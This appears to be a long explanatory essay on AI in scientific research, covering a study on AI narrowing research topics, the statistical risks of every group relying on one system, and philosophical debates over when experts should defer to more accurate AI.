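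The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They started with papers from eight AI journals and conferences, used the trained model to find other venues that mostly published AI work, and trained it again on papers from those venues. Experts then classified 1,320 papers, with three experts assigned to each. The experts agreed almost perfectly, and the model's F1 score against their classifications was 0.875. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

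Support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from the early twentieth century, are among the most common methods in these papers, most of which have little to do with chatbots. A biologist who asks a language model what to study next but does not mention it in her abstract counts as not using AI.

**Output and citations.** Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this gap could arise even if AI had no effect. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count any scientist who has published an AI paper as an AI user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to publish one.

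Suppose half of all scientists write five papers and half write 50, and that one paper in 100 uses AI, purely at random. If anyone with at least one such paper counts as an AI user, a scientist with five papers has a 5 per cent chance of being one, and a scientist with 50 has a 39 per cent chance. AI users would then average 45 papers and everyone else 22.5, so AI users would appear twice as productive even though AI had no effect on their output.

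Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This rules out some differences in talent and circumstances, but their careers can still diverge, and those who go on to publish more are more likely to have used AI. The team accepts that it cannot fully establish cause and effect.

**Breadth of topics.** To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to give each paper an embedding, as Aeneas does for inscriptions. The embedding's 768 numbers work like a position on a map of topics. For a sample of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, they calculated the centre c, which is the average position, and then the distance from it to the farthest paper:

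knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

The researchers sampled 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from each discipline, compared their knowledge extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger collection will usually contain a more distant paper, which increases its extent. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

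The measure depends on one paper in each sample, the one farthest from the centre. But Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which reflects how evenly all the papers are spread over topics, and found that AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

It is less clear that AI has narrowed science. The comparison is between AI papers and other papers in the same discipline, and adding AI papers to the others cannot reduce the ground they cover together. AI has narrowed a discipline only if it has drawn scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also cover less ground than the rest of their discipline. They also share much of their vocabulary, which may place them closer together on the map regardless of topic. Repeating the analysis for a dozen other methods would show whether a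 4.63 per cent difference is unusual.

Selection could produce the pattern in another way. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data distinguished the topics where scientists used AI most, while popularity, earlier impact and funding priorities made almost no difference. Scientists may simply use AI where there are enough data for it to work, and use other methods elsewhere. But if careers then depend on using AI, younger scientists have a reason to avoid questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena. This is the paper's main worry, and it seems reasonable, but it is a prediction about where scientists will move.

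Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite a work and k pairs of them are linked by a citation, their "follow-on engagement" is

2k ÷ n(n − 1)

Engagement is the share of possible pairs among a paper's citing papers that are linked. Ten citing papers form 45 possible pairs, so nine linked pairs would give 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds" of scientists who work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

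A more favourable reading is that papers citing the same AI paper may have no reason to cite one another because they come from different fields. Geologists and cancer researchers, for example, might both cite a paper on image recognition. Consistent with this, the papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of research (3.46 per cent) than those citing other papers. Hao and colleagues reply that the closest pairs of papers that did not cite one another were much closer together than the closest pairs that did, a possible sign of duplicated work. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger collection will tend to be closer.

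*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Research that adopted AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations, though the benefit depended heavily on how researchers used AI. These results and the findings on breadth could both be true. If 100 laboratories each apply a neural network to a different collection of medical scans, every paper may combine ideas in a new way even though the papers as a group cover a narrow range of research. Some of the novelty may also come from applying AI to a subject where few people had used it, which becomes easier and less original each year.

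To test for narrowing, researchers would need to measure whole fields before and after AI arrived, as the two conflicting studies of AlphaFold tried to do for proteins. They could compare fields where a large public dataset made AI practical with similar fields without one. In each field, they would sample the same number of papers each year, regardless of method, and track the share of work on questions with little data. The lottery for computing credits would allow a cleaner comparison, since the funder could check whether the winners moved towards data-rich topics.

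### When every group uses the same system

A monoculture is risky even if the system everyone uses is very accurate. Suppose nine groups study the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. Most of them will be wrong only if at least five are. There are 126 ways to choose the five, 84 ways to choose six, and so on, which gives

126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + … ≈ 0.0009

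The majority of the nine independent groups is therefore wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time. If all nine adopt the same AI system, and it is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, each group becomes more accurate. But they all make the same errors, so the majority is wrong 3 per cent of the time, more than 30 times as often as before. The field also loses the warning that disagreement gives. When a majority of independent groups is wrong, at least one other group almost always disagrees, but nine groups using the same system agree on every error.

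The effect depends on how many groups adopt the system.

| Groups using the system | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.35% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.0% |

The first group to adopt the system makes the field more reliable, because it adds an accurate and independent opinion. The harm comes as more groups adopt it. Each group still has a good reason to do so, because its own error rate would fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

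The calculation assumes that groups make mistakes independently. But real groups often learn from the same textbooks, use the same reference data and read one another's results. A group that gets an unexpected answer may also look for faults in its own work until its answer agrees with everyone else's.

Errors shared by all the groups make a large difference to this comparison. Suppose a flawed dataset misleads all nine groups on 2 per cent of questions, and each group also makes independent mistakes that bring its total error rate to 10 per cent. The majority is then wrong on about 2 per cent of questions, and adopting the AI system would make the field only about one and a half times as likely to be misled. If the dataset misled every group on 3 per cent of questions, the majority would do no better than the system.

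The harm from a shared system therefore depends on how independent researchers were before they adopted it. One could estimate their independence by giving several groups the same question and data and checking how often they make the same mistake. A group with strong evidence can also persuade the rest even when it is outnumbered, but this helps only if at least one group reached its answer in a different way.

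### Results that would count against harm

Anyone who argues that delegation is harmless should have evidence that skill remains stable. Small trials often miss real differences, so finding no significant difference would not be enough. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss they could tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. To rule out a fall of three percentage points in a detection rate of about 28 per cent, they would need some 3,500 unaided examinations in each group, more than three times as many as the experienced Norwegian endoscopists did in any phase. The tests would also have to include unusual cases, where people most need to notice that the system is wrong.

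Evidence that AI has not narrowed the range of research would have to come from whole fields. The claim that it has would be much weaker if topics stayed as varied in fields that adopted AI quickly as in similar fields that did not, and if questions with little data kept their share of papers and junior researchers. It would be weaker still if AI papers eventually spread to those questions as systems that need less data became available.

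Faster correction could make up for some shared errors. When researchers find a fault in a system that everyone uses, they can correct it once and rerun all the affected analyses, whereas groups with different faults have to find each one separately. AI checkers may also notice mistakes that referees missed. Correction times for old and new papers can't be compared directly, because any error already found in a 2026 paper must have been found quickly. For example, the error in Tirole's paper on asset bubbles took more than 40 years to correct, while OpenAI withdrew three faulty mathematics manuscripts within a day. A fair comparison would randomly sample papers from before and after a field adopted AI, have specialists search them for serious errors, and count how many of those errors were publicly corrected within two years of publication.

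## Whether to defer to a system more accurate than experts

Suppose fair tests have confirmed that an AI system dates inscriptions more accurately than any living historian. After a year studying one inscription, a historian concludes that it comes from the reign of Hadrian. The system dates it to the reign of his predecessor, Trajan. She has to decide how much weight to give her own reasons.

Long before AI, people had to decide whether to defer when an expert disagreed with them. Philosophers have given two main accounts of how to decide. One is that the expert's judgement should replace the person's own reasons, and the other is that the person should weigh it with everything else they know.

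### Replacing one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the replacement account for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski of the University of Oklahoma adapted it to belief. Her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) defends the pre-emption thesis, which holds that an authority's believing something is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. The thesis applies only if the person has judged, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself. She still has her other reasons, but they no longer count toward what she should believe, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being late.

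Zagzebski accepts that an object such as a GPS can be an authority in this sense, so an AI system presumably could be one too.

Raz argued for replacement by imagining someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does. This person makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. Whenever he still contradicts the authority, he is relying on the less accurate judge, so he would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashed 75 per cent of the time and subjects had to predict the next colour. Rats always chose green and were right 75 per cent of the time. People chose green about 75 per cent of the time, which would make them right in only 62.5 per cent of trials (0.75² + 0.25²).

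Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person can get a good track record without discarding her own reasons. She could follow the authority every time because she thinks its word outweighs her reasons, and she would be right just as often as if she had discarded them. She could do better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong, but she needs her own reasons to know that.

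Zagzebski allows a patient to stop treating a physician as an authority if his advice is absurd, such as telling her to take 4,000 pills an hour. But the patient recognises the absurdity only by comparing the advice with what she already knows about pills, and Lackey points out that this is weighing the advice against her own reasons. Similarly, a historian who had set aside her own reasons would have no grounds for surprise if a system dated a stone naming Hadrian to 50 BCE.

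Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser, like a trial witness whose testimony jurors weigh against the other side's. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may know that it is, but she has not seen the test results and could not answer the patient's questions about them. Lackey thinks a doctor needs more than this to assert a diagnosis outright. A researcher who publishes an AI system's conclusion without knowing the grounds for it is in much the same position, except that she may have no colleague to ask.

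### What an expert can add to a better system

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance. The system is right 90 per cent of the time and an expert 75 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. On average, 100 cases would turn out as follows.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| System wrong | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The system and the expert agree in 70 of 100 cases, and they are right in 67.5 of those, or about 96 per cent. In the 30 cases where they disagree, the system is right in 22.5, or 75 per cent.

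Odds give the same results. The system's answer is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, and the expert's is three times as likely. When they agree, the odds multiply to 27 to 1 that they are right. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in the system's favour. The expert therefore has reason to overrule the system only when her evidence is strong enough to have made her more than 90 per cent sure before she saw its answer.

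Raz is right that an expert with no other information should always adopt the system's answer. If she overruled it in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right in 82.5 per cent of cases instead of 90. His argument is even stronger than he made it, because she is right only 25 per cent of the time when she disagrees with the system, compared with 75 per cent overall.

But she should not be equally sure in every case. Someone who replaces her own reasons with the system's verdict will be 90 per cent sure each time, when she could be 96 per cent sure in the 70 cases where they agree and 75 per cent sure in the rest. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, finds the pre-emption thesis especially troublesome when the person and the authority already agree. The example suggests why, since her agreement with the system is evidence that she would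 have to ignore under the thesis.

Knowing where the expert and the system disagree is useful even if she never overrules it. The 30 disputed cases contain 7.5 of the system's 10 errors, whereas 30 random cases would contain about 3. A museum that can re-examine only 30 of 100 stones should start with the disputed ones.

She can also decline to reach a conclusion. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts pre-emption but thinks Zagzebski was wrong to justify it in the way Raz justified political authority. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but someone forming a belief can suspend judgement. Suppose a correct conclusion earns one point, a wrong one costs five and suspending judgement scores nothing:

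Following the system every time: 90 − (10 × 5) = 40

Suspending judgement when the expert disagrees: 67.5 − (2.5 × 5) = 55

Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that people should then do the same. This reply works if the authority has all the relevant evidence, but the system in the example has no access to the expert's opinion, so it cannot identify the 30 disputed cases. Zagzebski does accept that people who care more about avoiding falsehood than about finding truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often, and the scoring in this example reflects those priorities.

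These benefits disappear if the expert copies the system. The two then agree in all 100 cases and are right in 90, so her agreement adds no information. A reader who thought she had worked independently would expect fewer than four errors per 100 answers, but there would be ten. If she copied only half the time, 15 disagreements would remain, and they would reveal fewer than four of the ten errors. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argued that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. When the expert has copied, adding is clearly a mistake because it counts the same evidence twice.

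An expert who never looks at the system's answers may still share its errors. Suppose that both learned from a flawed catalogue, and that the system gets ten questions out of 100 wrong. The expert gives the same wrong answers to those ten and gets 15 others wrong. They would agree on 85 questions and be right on 75 of those, or 88 per cent, which is lower than the system's overall accuracy of 90 per cent. Aeneas learned from dates that historians had assigned, so its errors and a historian's are probably not fully independent.

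Lange turns the weighing account into a rule for AI. Users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

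A datable coin found under the historian's stone would meet the last condition if the system processes only the text and a picture. Lange suggests that a user with such evidence could weigh it against the system's answer, or give it to the system and ask for a new assessment.

The rule is practical, but less precise than the calculation. An expert who is right 75 per cent of the time is not comparable to the system in reliability, so a user following the rule would still defer when she disagrees, though her disagreement should make the user much less sure. Lange also expects that looking for exceptions will maintain experts' skills. That may be optimistic, since the Polish endoscopists could overrule their AI and still found fewer adenomas when working without it. Lange thinks few current systems warrant this kind of deference. Their developers would have to demonstrate sustained accuracy,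 keep checking it and give users a way to notice the exceptions. Some medical imaging systems with a single narrow task come close.

### Heidari and Mohseni's test

A rule for one user does not determine which tasks a whole field should delegate. Heidari and Mohseni propose two conditions for delegating at that level. A scientific community should delegate a task to AI only if it can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

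They divide understanding into the abilities to explain a claim, to challenge and if necessary reject it, and to carry on without any particular AI system. They think people will often still be able to explain what AI finds, and that relying on it too much is more likely to erode the other two.

Even an AI system that predicted people's values perfectly could not take over the choice of questions. Heidari and Mohseni compare such a system to one that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

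The test permits much more delegation in validation than in interpretation. Validation means checking that a result reproduces. The imaginary study found that a ban on new holiday homes had reduced building by 15 houses a year. An AI system can rerun the study's code and correct a mislabelled axis, since nobody needs to understand either step to defend the finding. But if a correction changes the estimate from 15 houses to five, the researchers have to understand what went wrong and why the new figure is right. Beginners should find and fix errors themselves until they are competent, because this is how they learn to avoid them.

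Interpretation means deciding what the result shows, for instance whether the ban caused the fall or the ski resorts were already losing visitors. Heidari and Mohseni think people form their understanding at this stage, so researchers should make the final judgement and a named author should answer for it. They also advise researchers to form their own interpretation before consulting AI, because seeing the system's first can anchor theirs to it. The example of the copying expert gives another reason for this order, since an interpretation formed afterwards is no longer independent.

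Heidari and Mohseni recommend this order only as good practice, because no one can observe what a researcher looked at first. But her colleagues can check whether she can defend her interpretation without AI, in a talk or a reply to referees. Heidari discloses that the wording of the two conditions in their own paper came from Claude's suggestions. Claude also drafted the section on whether AI could join the scientific community, using points she supplied. By their own test, what matters is whether they can defend the argument when questioned.

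The proposed labels "verified" and "understood" are meant for results that a field can use before anyone can explain them. A paper reporting a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why it holds. Later papers that rely on an unexplained result would say so, so that a chain of findings doesn't look better understood than it is. Funders would pay for research to explain these results, starting with those that many others depend on, those that would cause serious harm if they were wrong, and those that bear on what people should aim for.

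The labels have a practical advantage over rules about how researchers may use AI, because anyone can expose a false claim of understanding by asking the authors to explain the result. But the labels are too coarse to distinguish a theorem that three specialists can explain from one that every undergraduate learns. Both would count as understood, although the field could lose its understanding of the first much more easily.

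### Objections to requiring understanding

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die if we insisted that humans understand the research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test would not stop doctors from using a drug that has passed its trials but nobody can yet explain. In an emergency, researchers could even postpone understanding the research if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected or their representatives approved this democratically. The researchers would also have to disclose the decision and give the results priority for later explanation. An emergency leaves little time for a vote, so someone would need to set up the approval procedure in advance.

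This reply works well for a drug that already exists but less well for one that nobody has found yet, because money a laboratory spends explaining existing drugs can't fund the search for new ones. Heidari and Mohseni accept that trade-off for three reasons. They think understanding is valuable in itself, that it helps people anticipate and correct failures, and that a society needs it to govern itself. The first and third reasons rest on values, so better AI would not weaken them. The second depends partly on facts, and they concede that it would count for less if people could verify that AI was reliable and aligned with their aims.

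Heidari and Mohseni give two answers to the objection that science loses understanding all the time. The first is that specialists and toolmakers used to keep the understanding that other scientists lost, but AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. The second is that earlier tools automated single steps, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes.

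Both answers depend on how people use AI, which could change. Michael Rubinstein began explaining the Riemann proof within days of its release, with help from AI systems. If that became normal, AI might restore understanding about as fast as it displaced it, which would strengthen the objection. Tao, however, predicts that proofs will pile up faster than people can absorb them, which would weaken it.

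AI systems might also become members of the scientific community, and what they understood would then count as part of what science understands. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current systems do not answer to professional norms and have no reputation at stake. They admit that this could change, and that it would then be hard to deny such systems membership. Their argument therefore rests mainly on the value judgement that science serves human purposes, and that understanding serves those purposes only when humans have it. Someone who thinks it is good for the universe to be understood, no matter by whom, will reject this judgement, and evidence about AI cannot settle the disagreement.

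The most familiar objection is that scientists already depend on one another, as Hardwig's physicists did. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists rely on a colleague, somebody still understands the result and can answer questions about it. This reply works against systems whose results no human can explain, but not against one that could teach people the true reasons for its answers. They also claim that science should aim at understanding as well as knowledge, which is again a value judgement.

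### When reliability is enough

Heidari and Mohseni report that Ortmann thinks relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established. Durán and Jongsma, whom Lange cites, say much the same about medical AI. This position fits reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that under reliabilism, a system's outputs can be justified even if it understands nothing, provided it reliably tracks the truth.

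There are good reasons to defer to a more accurate system even when nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. People can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are right to trust the result. A clear explanation can also be wrong, so a patient may be better off with an opaque test that is right 90 per cent of the time than with a doctor who explains everything and is right 75 per cent of the time. Duede and Sullivan also argue, in different ways, that opacity is often harmless in itself.

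Researchers establish a system's reliability on past cases, but the next case may be different. Suppose that 90 of every 100 questions are routine and ten are unusual, and that the system is right on 95 per cent of the routine ones but only 45 per cent of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent (85.5 + 4.5 correct answers). If an expert is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds, she is less accurate overall, but people should follow her on the unusual questions because that would raise the total to 93 correct answers (85.5 + 7.5).

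A reliabilist can fairly reply that researchers should measure the system's accuracy on unusual questions separately. But recognising which questions are unusual often takes expert judgement. A test with 100 questions would also include only about ten unusual ones, too few for a precise estimate. Reliability may be all that trust requires, but a field that lost its experts would find it much harder to know when a system was reliable.

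### Fluent answers without judgement

Some critics think a language model's accuracy is irrelevant to whether to defer to it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which learned probabilities govern each step. On their account, this process distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true.

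Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare human judgement with a language model's processing in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. People perceive the world, make sense of situations, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, notice their own uncertainty and care about the consequences of what they conclude. The researchers argue that language models have only statistical patterns in text in place of these. The difference that matters most for deference concerns uncertainty. A person can realise that she doesn't know and withhold judgement, but they claim that a language model must always produce an output. They use the term "epistemia" for the result of relying on such models, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and readers feel that they know something without having judged it.

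This is too strong as a description of current systems. In the third batch of First Proof problems, one system declined to answer five of the ten. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, report that research agents compare sources, check their own intermediate steps and backtrack when they find conflicts. But they also report that models are often overconfident, misjudge the limits of their knowledge and generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback. Because Google develops such systems, its researchers are more persuasive when they report weaknesses than when they report strengths. The fault-lines argument is also about language models and doesn't cover systems such as AlphaFold, which gives a confidence score for every residue.

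Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia is harmful even when every answer is accurate, so no accuracy score could refute them. Their objection is close to Heidari and Mohseni's view that people should understand what they accept. A reliabilist would ask what a reader loses by accepting a correct answer from a source with a proven record.

Their claim about how people respond to fluent answers is easier to test. They cite research in which people treated fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, including a mock trial where jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. This complicates Lackey's suggestion that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still judge who explains the matter clearly and listens well. A language model can do both even when its answer is wrong.

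Researchers could measure how well experts resist wrong AI answers by giving them a mixture of right and wrong answers, each with an equally fluent explanation, and counting how often they accept each kind. An expert who accepted wrong answers as often as right ones would add no more to the system's accuracy than one who copied every answer.
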